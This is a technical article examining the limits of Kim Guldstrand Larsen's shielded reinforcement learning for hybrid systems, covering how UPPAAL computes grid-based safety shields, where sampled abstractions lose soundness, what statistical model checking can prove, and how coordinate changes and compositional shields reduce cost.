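# Limits and criticisms of Kim Guldstrand Larsen's model-based shielded learning

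## How Larsen's method computes a shield and learns within it

Kim Guldstrand Larsen is a Danish computer scientist who has been a professor at Aalborg University since 1993. According to CONFEST 2026's speaker biography, *Kim G. Larsen*, he is the prime investigator of UPPAAL, a tool that checks mathematical models of real-time systems against their requirements, and he received the CAV Award for it in 2013. The tool checked controllers that engineers wrote, and he and his coauthors have since extended it to compute controllers automatically and then to improve them with a learning algorithm.

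The controllers run physical machines such as cars, oil pumps and voltage converters. Reinforcement learning is an attractive way to build them. A program tries out actions in a simulation, records how well each one works, and gradually learns behaviour that performs well on average. Such behaviour can still lead to a rare disaster, so the usual remedy is to add a large penalty for unsafe behaviour during training. *Shielded Reinforcement Learning for Hybrid Systems* (Brorholt, Jensen and colleagues, 2023), which Larsen coauthored, tested penalties of 0, 10, 100 and 1,000 on several control problems. Higher penalties made the learned controllers safer but did not guarantee safety, and the controllers that performed best apart from safety were those that had trained under low penalties and broke the safety rules.

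Larsen's alternative is to remove the unsafe choices with a *shield*, a rule computed from a model of the system that gives, for each state, the actions after which safety can still be maintained. The learner can choose freely among those actions. When Larsen won a DKK 30 million grant for this work in 2021, he said in Aalborg University's *DKK 30 mill project grant for providing a safety shield* (2021) that the aim was to combine machine learning with techniques capable of absolute guarantees, but added, "I am not saying that things will be 100 percent accurate".

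### The original workflow

UPPAAL Stratego, which David, Jensen, Larsen and colleagues presented in *Uppaal Stratego* (2015), was the first tool to combine the two parts of the method. Its input is a *stochastic priced timed game*, a model with clocks and running costs in which a controller chooses some moves and an environment makes the rest at random. In the paper's example, a household shares one newspaper. Only one person can read a section at a time, and nobody knows exactly how long each section will take. The tool can look for a strategy that guarantees everyone finishes within 100 minutes, and then, among those strategies, for one that keeps a favoured reader's expected wait short.

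Stratego first removes the costs and probabilities from the model, which leaves a plain timed game. The same events are possible, but the environment is now an opponent that picks the worst possible outcome instead of moving at random. UPPAAL Tiga, an older branch of the tool, then solves this game and returns a safety strategy, preferably the most permissive one, which allows every action it safely can. Finally, Stratego restores the costs and probabilities, restricts the controller to the actions the strategy allows, and runs reinforcement learning on the restricted model.

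Discarding the probabilities loses nothing for safety, because a strategy that must never fail has to survive every possible outcome, however unlikely. Ashok, Kretinsky and colleagues (2019) state formally in *SOS* that whether a strategy is safe depends only on which outcomes have a probability above zero. The probabilities matter again when the aim is to keep some quantity low on average. In their running example, one car follows another, whose driver may brake or accelerate at any time. Tiga computes which accelerations keep a safe distance whatever the front car does, and the learner then finds out how to follow as closely as possible on average.

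This division of labour is the method's main attraction, because the proof of safety depends only on the shield. The learning algorithm may get stuck at a mediocre solution, and Larsen (2019), in *Synthesis of Safe, Optimal and Compact Strategies for Stochastic Hybrid Games*, concedes that the original one sometimes could. The resulting controller is then further from optimal but still safe, since the learner could pick only safe actions.

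### The bouncing ball

Timed games have clocks that all advance at the same rate, and algorithms can solve these games exactly. Most machines are harder to describe. The state of a *hybrid system* changes both continuously, following differential equations, and in sudden jumps. The Aalborg group had to find another way to compute shields for these systems. Their standard example is a ball that a player must keep bouncing.

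The ball's state consists of its height *p* in metres and its velocity *v* in metres per second, which is positive when the ball rises. Between bounces and hits, only gravity acts, so *p*′ = *v* and *v*′ = −9.81. Every 0.1 seconds the player chooses between *hit* and *no hit*. A hit has an effect only if the ball is at 4 metres or higher. It sends a rising ball back down, at a speed that increases with how fast the ball was rising, and it speeds up a slowly falling ball to 4 metres per second. The ball rebounds from the floor at a random fraction of its impact speed, between 0.85 and 0.97. The player loses one point for each hit and fails when the ball comes to rest. The 2023 paper counts the ball as dead once it is within a centimetre of the floor and moving at no more than 1 metre per second.

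In this example, failure becomes inevitable well before it happens. The height of a bounce is proportional to the square of the rebound speed, and the weakest rebound brings the ball back to about 72 per cent of the height from which it fell. A ball dropped from 5.5 metres may therefore rise to just under 4 metres. If it does, no hit can reach it from then on, and each bounce is lower than the last. The ball keeps bouncing for a while, so the failure is not yet visible. A shield that checked only the next 0.1 seconds would detect it too late, so the computation has to work backwards from the failure to the last moment at which a hit could have prevented it.

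### From cells to a shield

The requirement is a *safety property*, a set of allowed states that the system must never leave. For the ball, this set contains every state in which it has not come to rest. There are infinitely many such states, so the method begins by laying a grid over the state space and treating each box, or *cell*, as a single state. *UPPAAL COSHY* (Brorholt, Høeg-Petersen and colleagues, 2025) describes the tool that now automates the whole procedure. In that paper, the grid for the ball divides velocities from −13 to 13 into 1,300 intervals and heights from 0 to 11 metres into 550. Each combination occurs twice, once for a ball in the air and once for a stopped one, which makes 1,430,000 cells.

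Next comes a record of how the system can move between cells. Write $T(s,a)(s')$ for the probability density of arriving in state $s'$ one decision later, after taking action $a$ in state $s$. The method records a transition from cell $C$ to cell $C'$ under action $a$ whenever any state in $C$ can reach any state in $C'$:

$$C \xrightarrow{a} C' \quad \text{exactly when} \quad T(s,a)(s') > 0 \ \text{ for at least one pair } s \in C,\ s' \in C'.$$

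The cells and transitions together form the *abstraction*, a finite model of the continuous system. The controller and the environment play a *safety game* on this model. The controller chooses an action, and the environment then chooses the next cell from those the action can lead to.

A single state in a cell is enough to create a transition, so the environment has more power in the game than in the physical system. It chooses how well the ball rebounds and, in effect, where in the cell the ball started. Larger cells make this second choice a greater advantage. The Coshy paper reports that with a coarser grid, the shield for the ball forbids more actions and may allow none at all. The shield is therefore "most permissive" only for a given grid, and some of the actions it forbids may turn out to be safe when the grid is finer.

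Solving the game means finding the cells from which the controller can stay safe forever. Let $\mathcal{C}^0_\varphi$ be the cells that lie wholly inside the safety property $\varphi$. The set of safe cells $\mathcal{C}_\varphi$ is the largest set for which

$$\mathcal{C}_\varphi = \mathcal{C}^0_\varphi \cap \{\, C \mid \exists a.\ \forall C'.\ C \xrightarrow{a} C' \implies C' \in \mathcal{C}_\varphi \,\}.$$

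A cell is safe if it lies inside the safety property and offers at least one action that leads only to safe cells, whatever the environment does. This definition is circular because $\mathcal{C}_\varphi$ appears on both sides of the equation, and a set that satisfies such an equation is called a *fixed point*. The definition uses the largest fixed point because the empty set is also one, and a shield built on the empty set would forbid every action.

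The algorithm resolves this circularity by starting with all the cells in $\mathcal{C}^0_\varphi$ and deleting any cell where every action might lead outside the set. Those deletions may leave other cells without a safe action, so it checks the remaining cells again until a pass deletes nothing. It must eventually stop because the number of cells is finite.

For the ball, the cells in which it has stopped are removed at the start. The early passes remove cells close to the floor where the ball is so slow that its next bounce may be its last. Later passes work back along the ball's path, through higher and faster bounces, until they reach cells at 4 metres and above. Some of these remain because hitting the ball leads only to remaining cells, even though doing nothing might lead to a removed one. Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues (2025), in *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, a survey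 by other researchers in the field, describe the same computation as growing a set of dangerous states instead of shrinking a set of safe ones, and note that it takes time proportional to the size of the game graph.

Once the safe cells are known, the most permissive shield can be read off directly. In each safe cell it allows exactly those actions whose every recorded transition ends in a safe cell:

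$$\nu_\varphi(C) = \{\, a \mid \forall C'.\ C \xrightarrow{a} C' \implies C' \in \mathcal{C}_\varphi \,\}.$$

Brorholt and colleagues' 2023 plot of the shield for the ball shows large regions where both actions are safe, large regions where neither is, and only a small area between them where the player has to hit. So in most states where a safe action exists, the learner can choose either action.

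Both Aalborg papers state a theorem that extends a shield for the cells to the real-valued heights and velocities. If $\nu$ is a shield for the cells, then the rule that looks up the cell containing the current state and allows the actions that $\nu$ allows there is a shield for the continuous model. Suppose the system is in a safe cell and takes an allowed action. Its next state lies in some cell $C'$, and the abstraction contains the transition to $C'$. The shield allows an action only if all its transitions from the current cell end in safe cells, so $C'$ is safe. The same argument applies to every later step.

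That argument depends mainly on its middle step, which requires the abstraction to be *sound*, meaning that it includes every transition the model can make. If one is missing, the system may move into a cell that the algorithm didn't check when it allowed the action, and the theorem no longer applies to what follows. The theorem also covers only the moments when the controller acts. Ashok and colleagues, who worked with an earlier version of the method, used a separate numerical technique with guaranteed error bounds for the time in between.

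### Learning under the shield

A finished shield can enter the process at two points. In *pre-shielding* it is active during training, and the learner only ever chooses among safe actions. In *post-shielding* the learner trains without it, and the shield corrects the finished controller whenever that controller is about to do something unsafe. (Könighofer and colleagues use the same two words for a different distinction. For them a pre-shield hands the learner a list of safe actions and a post-shield overwrites unsafe ones, and either can be in place during training. The Aalborg meaning applies from here on.)

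The final controller obeys the shield in both cases, so the choice affects cost but not the safety guarantee. In the car-following problem, Brorholt and colleagues measured an average cost of 6,912 for a pre-shielded controller and 11,371 for a post-shielded one that picked a safe action at random whenever the shield intervened. Choosing the replacement actions to minimise cost lowered the second figure by only 5.3 per cent. Their explanation is that a controller trained without the shield may have learned a plan that depends on unsafe moves, and correcting those moves one at a time does not produce a good safe plan. The pre-shielded controller trained with the shield in place, so it learned the best plan it could find using only safe actions.

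The Coshy paper tests the complete process on the ball. Trained to minimise hits, a learner with no shield and no penalty soon stopped hitting the ball, and all 10,000 of its simulated runs failed. With the shield but no learning, a player choosing at random among the allowed actions kept the ball in the air but hit it more often than necessary. Learning under the shield reduced the number of hits to about 35 in two minutes, and none of 10,000 runs failed. This last check used *statistical model checking*, which estimates the probability of failure from many simulated runs and gives a confidence interval for it. Here the 99 per cent confidence interval was zero to 0.053 per cent.

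The shielded controller was tested even though the theorem would make testing unnecessary if its premise held. The premise may not hold, because both the 2023 prototype and Coshy find the transitions by simulation, which can miss some. The number of grid cells also grows exponentially with the number of state variables, so the computation is infeasible for large enough systems. The guarantee also applies only to the model, as Könighofer and colleagues stress. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues, 2026), from the Aalborg group itself, calls the need for a fully specified model a strong assumption.

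## Whether the computed shield is sound

A sound abstraction is hard to build because an algorithm must determine, for every action and every pair of cells, whether the action can take some state in the first cell to some state in the second.

In their 2023 paper, Brorholt and colleagues write this question out for the ball. Let $F((p,v),t)$ be the ball's height and velocity after $t$ seconds of free flight, and let $P$ be the 0.1 seconds between decisions. If the player does nothing, a ball in cell $C$ can reach cell $C'$ exactly when

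$$\exists (p,v)\in C.\ F((p,v),P)\in C' \ \lor\ \exists \beta\in[0.85,0.97].\ \exists t'\le P.\ \exists v'.\ F((p,v),t')=(0,v') \land F((0,-\beta v'),P-t')\in C'.$$

The part before the "or" sign describes a ball that stays in the air. The rest describes one that reaches the floor at time $t'$ and leaves it with a fraction $\beta$ of its impact speed. The formula contains only polynomials, so a known algorithm can decide whether it is true, but its running time may be doubly exponential (the exponent itself grows exponentially). Brorholt (2022), in *Shielded AI for Hybrid Systems*, a master's thesis that Larsen co-supervised, tried to simplify the corresponding formulas. This worked for a ball in free flight, but once a bounce was possible, the mathematics package Maple produced intermediate equations hundreds of lines long and no usable answer.

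For other models, such as those whose equations contain sines or cosines, the question can be undecidable, meaning that no algorithm answers it correctly in every case. Reachability for hybrid systems is also undecidable in general.

### Finding transitions by simulation

The 2023 paper therefore estimates the transitions. The algorithm places $n$ evenly spaced points along each dimension of a cell, or $n^k$ points for a system with $k$ variables. It simulates each action from each point until the next decision and records a transition to every cell in which a simulation ends. With $n=4$, the ball example takes 16 simulations per cell and action. The algorithm can treat a random quantity as another dimension and sample it in the same way. If the quantity's worst value is known, the simulations can use that value instead, which for the ball is the weakest rebound.

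The grid exaggerates what the environment can do, which makes the shield too strict, but sampling can make the shield unsafe because it leaves transitions out. A state between two sample points may reach a cell in which no simulation ended. The theorem about the continuous model then no longer applies, and Brorholt and colleagues accept that "hard safety guarantees are out of reach".

They argue that their shields work in practice because more sample points can make the estimate accurate, and because the abstraction works with whole cells and so is often robust to small errors. To test the accuracy, they drew 100 million random states of the ball, took a random action from each, and checked whether the algorithm had recorded the resulting transition. With only three points per dimension and cells no wider than 1, it had recorded more than 99 per cent of them. Adding points improved this figure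 more than shrinking the cells did.

An error rate of 1 per cent is less reassuring than it sounds, because the player makes 1,200 decisions in a two-minute run. If a run visited states as evenly as the test did, that rate would mean about a dozen unrecorded transitions per run. A shield could still work only if nearly all of them ended in cells that were safe anyway. So the robustness of the cells probably matters more than the accuracy of the sampling, although the paper does not separate the two effects.

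In the thesis, Brorholt computed the shield for the ball with 16 points per cell and again with 256. The two shields differed in 88 of 520,000 cells, and the one computed with more points was stricter, as one would expect if the smaller sample had missed some dangerous transitions. Brorholt thought the remaining gaps were probably insignificant, since the grid's exaggeration "might hopefully correct" for them.

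### The ball and the voltage converter

The 2023 paper compares the sampled shields for the ball with shields built using JuliaReach, a tool that computes a set guaranteed to contain every state the system can reach. The set may also include states the system can't reach, so the resulting shield is sound but can be too strict. To test the sampled shields, the researchers had a player choose random actions for a million runs while the shield corrected the unsafe ones.

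| Cell width | Method | Computing time | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | Sampling, *n* = 2 | 1 min 50 s | Unsafe run found |
| 0.02 | Sampling, *n* = 4 | 2 min 14 s | No unsafe run |
| 0.01 | Sampling, *n* = 2 | 16 min 49 s | No unsafe run |
| 0.01 | Sampling, *n* = 4 | 19 min | No unsafe run |
| 0.01 | JuliaReach, time step 0.002 | 24 h 30 min | Initial state judged unsafe |
| 0.01 | JuliaReach, time step 0.001 | 41 h 5 min | Safe by construction |

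Sampling was about 130 times faster than the JuliaReach computation that succeeded. At a width of 0.02, JuliaReach could not prove that any safe strategy existed. Brorholt and colleagues point out that the ball is a favourable case for JuliaReach because the ball's equations are linear between bounces.

In the unsafe run at *n* = 2, the grid's exaggeration did not make up for what the sampling had missed, so the danger is real. However, when the researchers compared a sampled shield with the JuliaReach one, the two largely agreed, and JuliaReach's was slightly stricter. This may be better evidence for the sampled shield than the million runs, because a player who takes only actions that JuliaReach's sound shield allows can never fail. Any failure must therefore begin in the small area where the sampled shield allows more.

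The two errors can also cancel out, as they seem to have done for the DC-DC boost converter, a circuit that turns 10 volts into 15 and must keep its output within half a volt of 15. With cells 0.05 wide and two points per dimension, the algorithm produced a shield with no observed failures. With three or four points, it classified the initial state as unsafe, so there was no usable shield. The extra points must have revealed transitions that two points had missed, and these were real because each came from a simulation. But the initial state was apparently safe, since with cells of 0.02 or 0.01 the algorithm found a shield at every sampling density, and none of these shields failed in testing.

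The likely explanation is that the coarse grid exaggerated the environment's power so much that no strategy could win the game, and that sparse sampling missed enough transitions to make it winnable again. The shield at *n* = 2 may well be safe, but the method does not establish that it is. Someone who judged the settings by whether the algorithm returned a shield would be misled into choosing the least thorough sampling.

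### What a million clean runs prove

Without the theorem, the case for a sampled shield rests mainly on statistical model checking. Suppose each run fails with probability $p$, independently of the others. The chance of seeing no failure in $N$ runs is then $(1-p)^N$. According to UPPAAL's *Confidence Intervals*, a page of the tool's manual, UPPAAL uses the Clopper-Pearson method, which works with these exact probabilities. A two-sided 99 per cent interval leaves half a per cent of error at each end, so after $N$ clean runs its upper limit is the value of $p$ for which

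$$(1-p)^N = 0.005, \qquad\text{so}\qquad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.005}{N} \approx \frac{5.3}{N}.$$

For 10,000 clean runs this gives 0.053 per cent, the figure UPPAAL returned for the learned ball controller in the Coshy paper. For a million clean runs it gives 5.3 failures per million.

A million two-minute runs amount to 3.8 years of operation. If a failure is as likely in any two minutes of a long run as in the first two, the bound still permits one failure about every 260 days. At that rate, a thousand such machines would have nearly four failures a day in total. The true rate may be far lower, or zero, but the test cannot establish that. Lowering the bound to one failure per billion runs would take 5.3 billion runs without a failure, or about 20,000 years of simulated operation.

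Some of the printed figures do not fit this formula. The 2023 paper reports a million test runs for the ball, which should give a safety probability of at least 99.9995 per cent. It prints that number for the other models but 99.9999 per cent for the ball, which would require more than five million clean runs, or about 3.5 million with generous rounding. The Coshy paper prints a figure that is too low. It reports shields that are at least 99.47 per cent safe after 10,000 clean runs, when the formula gives 99.947 per cent. The printed figure would fit 1,000 runs, or a dropped digit. Neither discrepancy changes the argument much, and Brorholt and colleagues have published the code and sample results for the 2023 experiments, so others can recompute the ball's figure.

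The choice of policy matters more, because a bound of this kind holds only for the policy that produced the runs. The million-run tests used a random policy. The 2023 paper explains that a learned controller may have learned to act safely most of the time and so would not test the shield as much. That makes sense for a learner trained with penalties for failure.

A learner that only minimises cost could behave quite differently from a random player. In the Coshy experiment, the cost counted only hits, and a stopped ball needs no more hits, so a learner could have lowered its cost by exploiting a gap in the shield that let the ball stop. A random player tends to hit the ball well before the shield would force a hit, so it may seldom visit the states where a gap would matter. Neither paper discusses the learner's incentive to exploit gaps.

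There is some evidence that it did no harm. None of the learned controller's 10,000 runs failed, though the resulting bound is a hundred times looser than the one for a random player. In the thesis, Brorholt also tested a "layabout" that hit the ball only when the shield forced it to, which keeps play at the edge of what the shield allows. It never failed either, but the thesis gives queries of only 1,000 runs for the ball. The layabout also needed about 69 hits in two minutes, against about 37 for a controller trained under the shield, so minimising hits does not simply mean waiting until the last moment. A learner that trains for 12,000 runs is also unlikely to find a very rare gap by chance. None of the three works reports a harsher test that rewards a learner for making the ball stop, to see whether it can get past the shield.

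### Settings in UPPAAL Coshy that can break a shield

Coshy automates the 2023 method for a wide range of UPPAAL models, and this generality adds new ways to miss transitions, most importantly in models with random outcomes. For the 2023 experiments, the researchers wrote the sampling code for each model by hand and could space points evenly over the random outcomes. Detecting randomness automatically in a UPPAAL model proved difficult, so Coshy lets the simulator draw outcomes at random and repeats each simulation *m* times. Brorholt and colleagues concede in the Coshy paper that this may miss "some corner-case behavior".

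Random sampling may miss dangerous outcomes. With two variables and *n* = 3, a cell has nine sample points. If a dangerous outcome has a 1 per cent chance from each point, then with *m* = 1, the setting used for the ball, all nine simulations miss it about 91 per cent of the time. With *m* = 20, the setting for the boost converter, the simulations still miss it about 16 per cent of the time. A miss does no harm if another simulation reaches the same cell. But random draws are most likely to miss unlikely outcomes, which a shield must account for. The Coshy paper says that many sources of randomness could be sampled systematically and leaves this to future work.

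The user also decides which variables the grid includes. Coshy simulates each cell as though every omitted variable had its initial value whenever the controller makes a decision. This is harmless for a variable that only adds up costs, or for a clock that always reads zero when the controller acts. For other variables it can lead to what the Coshy paper calls an "unsound shield", and the UPPAAL manual's page *Syntax of Controller Synthesis* carries a similar warning. One of the 2023 models is an oil pump that must stay off for two seconds once switched off. If a user left out the clock that measures those two seconds, Coshy could compute a shield for a pump that is always free to restart, and the real pump might let the oil supply run too low.

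Coshy must also handle states outside the grid, such as a ball flying higher or faster than the limits the user has set. It sends all such states to a single dummy cell that leads only back to itself. By default, the tool stops with an error when a simulation reaches this cell. The user can instead declare the cell safe or unsafe, or have the tool decide by sampling some states outside the limits. Declaring it unsafe makes the shield more restrictive, so the shield for the ball forbids some hits that would make the ball too fast. If the cell is declared safe, the tool does not check what happens after the system leaves the grid. That is reasonable for the ball, because a fast ball is in no danger of stopping, but it could hide a crash when a car leaves the grid at high speed. Sampling carries the same risk whenever the sample misses the unsafe states.

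Coshy also uses sampling to decide initially which cells satisfy the safety property. This check is exact when the model marks failure with a separate location, as it does for the stopped ball. But if a safety limit cuts through the middle of a cell, it could fall between the sample points and be missed.

### Ways to recover a guarantee

A shield can be safe even if the computation that produced it was unsound, and a separate proof could establish its safety. In 2023 Brorholt and colleagues proposed verifying the finished strategies with formal methods as future work. This would require proving that every action the shield allows leads only to safe cells. The proof would need the kind of sound reachability analysis that took JuliaReach 41 hours, but only for the allowed actions. The Coshy paper, published two years later, relies on statistical model checking to evaluate its shields and does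 not list formal verification as future work.

Larsen's group also had a sound method before it turned to sampling. *Guaranteed Control Synthesis for Continuous Systems in Uppaal Tiga* (Larsen, Le Coënt and colleagues, 2019), a paper from a 2018 workshop, used a guaranteed version of Euler's method, which approximates a curved path by short straight steps. The guaranteed version comes from *Control Synthesis of Nonlinear Sampled Switched Systems using Euler's Method* (2017), by Adrien Le Coënt and three coauthors, and follows a ball of possible states instead of one point. If the system obeys $x' = f(x)$ and starts within distance $r$ of a point $\tilde{x}$, then after $t$ seconds it lies within a computable distance $\delta(r,t)$ of $\tilde{x} + t f(\tilde{x})$. Tiga can treat every state within that distance as possible, so it misses no real behaviour.

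To compute $\delta$, the method needs a limit on how fast two nearby solutions can drift apart. The condition is that $f$ is *one-sided Lipschitz*, meaning that for some constant $\lambda$ and all states $x$ and $y$,

$$(f(x)-f(y))\cdot(x-y) \le \lambda\,\lVert x-y\rVert^2.$$

The method covers *sampled switched systems*, in which the state follows differential equations and both the controller and the environment change mode only at fixed intervals. The car-following problem fits this description if both drivers choose a new acceleration once a second. Larsen and colleagues found the guaranteed strategy for this problem only slightly more cautious than an earlier one without a guarantee, so a user need not accept a merely statistical shield there. The bouncing ball doesn't fit, because its velocity jumps when it hits the floor, which can happen between the fixed intervals.

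The Euler method can also fail on systems it covers. In *Guaranteed safe controller synthesis for switched systems using analytical solutions*, Goorden, Larsen and colleagues applied it to ponds that hold back storm water, and the error bounds grew so quickly that the computer could no longer store them as integers. They suspect the cause is the error region's spherical shape, which gives every variable the same margin of error. Uncertainty about the water level therefore spreads to the rainfall, even when the rainfall is exactly zero.

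Their replacement uses exact solutions of the differential equations and keeps separate upper and lower bounds for each variable. The solutions must be monotone, meaning that a system starting from higher values never falls below one starting from lower values. Following the corners of the box of possible states is then enough. The bounds also hold between decisions, which the grid method does not check. For car following, the bounds were as tight as integers allow, and the Euler method needed about 60 steps per second to come close to them.

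Goorden and colleagues obtained a guaranteed controller for the ponds with a horizon of five hours. With a six-hour horizon, the computation ran out of memory even on a cluster with 200 GB. The bouncing ball remains future work for this method too, because the method still assumes that the environment changes mode only at fixed times.

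## Why the cost grows, and what has been done to reduce it

The grid method needs too much time and memory once a system has more than a few variables, and a short calculation shows why. Suppose the state has $k$ variables, and variable $i$ has range $R_i$ and cells of width $\gamma_i$. The number of cells is then

$$N=\frac{R_1}{\gamma_1}\times\frac{R_2}{\gamma_2}\times\dots\times\frac{R_k}{\gamma_k}.$$

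With $|A|$ actions, $n$ sample points per dimension and $m$ repetitions of each simulation, the algorithm runs

$$N\cdot|A|\cdot n^k\cdot m$$

simulations. For the ball's 1,430,000 cells in Coshy, with two actions, three sample points per dimension and $m=1$, this comes to as many as 25.7 million simulations, and Brorholt and colleagues report a computing time of 218 seconds.

If every variable has $b$ intervals, the formula simplifies to $|A|\cdot m\cdot(bn)^k$, so each additional variable multiplies the work by $bn$. With 100 intervals and three sample points, that is a factor of 300. Greater precision also requires more computation, because halving all the cell widths multiplies the number of cells by $2^k$.

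*Compositional Shielding and Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems* (Brorholt, Larsen and Schilling, 2024) studies a platoon of cars driving in a line, a system that soon becomes too large as cars are added. The state consists of each car's speed and the gap between each pair of neighbours, so $n$ cars need $2n-1$ variables. Three cars need 5 and ten cars need 19, although each driver observes only 3: the car's own speed, the speed of the car ahead and the gap between them.

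As a rough illustration, suppose each speed can take 16 values and each gap 200. One driver's three variables then have 51,200 combinations. A platoon of three cars has 164 million, and a platoon of ten has about $6\times10^{32}$. The number of joint actions grows too. The environment controls the front car, and each of the other cars can brake, hold its speed or accelerate, so there are 9 joint actions for three cars and 19,683 for ten.

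### Changing the coordinates

Sometimes a grid has to be fine only because its cells fit the system badly. *Efficient Shield Synthesis via State-Space Transformation* (Brorholt, Høeg-Petersen and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a point that circles an obstacle. The point stays at the same distance from the centre, so it never hits the obstacle if it starts outside it. But a square cell contains parts of many circles, and some of them lead into cells that touch the obstacle. With cells of width 1, the algorithm deletes one cell after another until none is left. If the grid divides the plane by angle and radius instead, each ring of cells leads only to itself, and the algorithm deletes only the cells that touch the obstacle.

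The same idea works for any change of coordinates $f$ that the computer can reverse. To find out where a state $t$ leads under action $a$, the algorithm converts it back to the original coordinates, runs the model there, and converts the result:

$$\delta_T(t,a)=f\big(\delta_S(f^{-1}(t),a)\big).$$

Here $\delta_S$ gives the possible next states in the original coordinates and $\delta_T$ gives them in the new ones. The safety game is otherwise unchanged. Brorholt and colleagues prove that a shield computed in the new coordinates is also a shield for the original system. In their experiments, they still found the transitions by sampling, so the doubts about soundness remain.

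For the ball, they replaced height by mechanical energy, which for a mass of one kilogram is

$$e = 9.81\,p+\tfrac12 v^2.$$

The ball's energy changes only when it bounces or the player hits it. Energy also determines how high the ball can still rise. Below 39.24 joules, the ball can't reach 4 metres, so no hit can save it. This limit is a straight line in terms of energy, but in terms of height and velocity it is a curve, which a rectangular grid needs many small cells to follow.

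| Model | Cells before | Cells after | Time before | Time after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite among obstacles | 176,400 | 27,300 | 2 min 41 s | 10 s |
| Bouncing ball | 520,000 | 650 | 19 min | 1.3 s |
| Cart-pole | 900 | 400 | 0.51 s | 0.24 s |

The two "before" figures for the ball, 520,000 cells and 19 minutes, may come from different grids. The model that Brorholt and colleagues used in 2023 has heights from 0 to 10 and velocities from −14 to 14, which would take 2.8 million cells of width 0.01 or 700,000 of width 0.02. A grid of 520,000 cells is much closer in size to the coarser one, for which sampling took about two minutes. The 19 minutes were for the finer one. If the two-minute figure is the right comparison, the computation became about 100 times faster, rather than nearly 900 times.

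The bigger cells did not make the learned controllers worse. The ball needed 36.6 hits on average under the new shield, against 37.6 under the old one. The satellite earns a reward for each destination it visits, and its average reward rose from 0.79 to 1.50, possibly because the old grid closed off a safe region around the central obstacle.

But a poor choice of coordinates can make the shield useless. When Brorholt and colleagues paired energy with height instead of with velocity, the algorithm marked every cell unsafe. Energy and height determine the ball's speed but not whether it is rising or falling, so each cell mixes two different situations.

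The researchers knew enough physics to choose good coordinates for the satellite and the ball, but the cart-pole, a pole balanced on a moving cart, has no conserved quantity that they could use. They started with a 20 by 20 grid over the pole's angle $\theta$ and angular velocity $\omega$. The full algorithm deletes every cell of a grid this coarse, but stopping after three steps left a rough outline of the regions where the controller must push left or right. They fitted a cubic polynomial $p(\theta)$ to the middle of this outline and replaced $\omega$ by $\omega-p(\theta)$, which flattened the boundaries. A 20 by 20 grid then produced a usable shield. The gain is modest, since the original coordinates needed only 30 by 30 cells. A general procedure for finding such transformations is still future work.

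All three examples use two-dimensional grids. Better coordinates allow fewer intervals per variable, but in these examples they do not change the number of variables. Even with only five intervals per variable, a grid over the 19 variables of the ten-car platoon would have 19 trillion cells.

### Splitting the shield between several controllers

In the platoon, every gap must stay above 0 and below 200 metres, and two cars that collide stop and can no longer be driven. Each driver observes only three variables, so an obvious plan is to compute a small shield for each car and make that car responsible for the gap in front of it.

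This fails for every car except the last. If the cars are numbered from the back, car 1 follows car 2. Car 1 has nothing behind it, and a shield for it exists. Car 2 might be safe with respect to car 3, but car 1 could hit it from behind, and the wrecked car 2 would then be unable to avoid car 3. No action of car 2 is therefore safe in the safety game, so no shield for it exists. Brorholt and colleagues note that letting car 2 observe the gap behind it would not help.

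A human driver copes with this by trusting the driver behind, and *assume-guarantee reasoning* makes such trust rigorous. Let $\varphi_i$ be the promise that controller $i$ keeps its own gap safe. The rule allows each controller to rely on the promises of those before it in a fixed order:

$$\langle \varphi_1\wedge\dots\wedge\varphi_{i-1}\rangle\ \text{controller } i\ \langle\varphi_i\rangle\ \text{ for every } i \quad\Longrightarrow\quad \varphi_1\wedge\dots\wedge\varphi_n .$$

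The left bracket contains what the shield for controller $i$ may assume, and the right bracket contains what it must guarantee. Car 1's shield assumes nothing and guarantees that car 1 never hits car 2, so the computation for car 2 can leave out collisions from behind. With those collisions left out, a shield for car 2 exists, and its guarantee allows the same simplification for car 3. The guarantees are used only while the shields are being computed. Once the cars are driving, each shield uses only its own three variables and needs no messages from the others.

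The fixed order prevents circular arguments. Suppose two cars approach each other on a narrow road, and each car's shield must guarantee that they don't collide. If each shield could assume the other's guarantee, that assumption alone would rule out a collision, and both shields could allow the cars to drive straight on.

Computing a separate shield for each car takes far less time than computing one central shield. Brorholt and colleagues stopped computing a central shield for three cars after 12 hours, when it was less than 3 per cent complete. At a steady pace it would have taken more than 400 hours. When they lowered the maximum gap from 200 metres to 50, the central shield took 78 minutes and the separate shields took 3 seconds. For the full 200 metres, a shield for one car took 6.5 seconds. The cars are all alike, so the same shield served all nine controlled cars in a platoon of ten.

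The other example, a chemical plant, has a less regular structure. Ten production units pass material to one another and finally to two consumers. No tank may overflow, and the two units that supply the consumers must not run dry. One of these units can't guarantee this alone, because its outside supplier may deliver less than the consumer demands. The solution was to make every unit guarantee that it won't run dry, including those that the original requirement allowed to be empty. Two kinds of shield were enough, one for units with a single outgoing pipe and one for units with two, and computing them took less than a second.

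The additional promises forbid some behaviour that was already safe. A central shield can also allow combinations of actions that are safe only because the controllers coordinate. More importantly, the promises have to be devised by a person. Brorholt and colleagues wrote theirs by hand and call finding them "an art", although they found it reasonably easy in both examples. Their method also assumes finitely many discrete states. This allows absolute guarantees that were not possible with the sampled shields, but they leave continuous systems to future work.

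*Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Adalat, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli, 2026) addresses both the handwritten promises and the fixed order. Its program generates possible sets of promises up to a chosen complexity and tests each set. In the largest environments, it tested up to 12,001 sets and certified up to 390 as safe. The controllers may rely on one another in a circle because the program checks each set as a whole. It looks for states from which all the promises will always be kept, whatever combination of individually allowed actions the controllers take.

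In one of their examples, two agents hold doors open by standing on pressure plates while a third runs through. The runner must always have a way back until it reaches the goal. If the runner's shield has to allow for the others stepping off at any time, it keeps the runner away from the doors. The shield can let the runner through once the others are guaranteed to stay on the plates.

However, this automation may give up some of the Aalborg method's efficiency. To certify a set of promises, the program of Adalat and colleagues builds a product of the entire state space with a small automaton for each promise. The Aalborg shields take little computation because they don't require building the entire state space. The newer method removes most of the handwork, but its computation appears to grow exponentially with the number of variables again. Adalat and colleagues tested it in six environments,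 including the platoon, and list avoiding exhaustive enumeration as future work.

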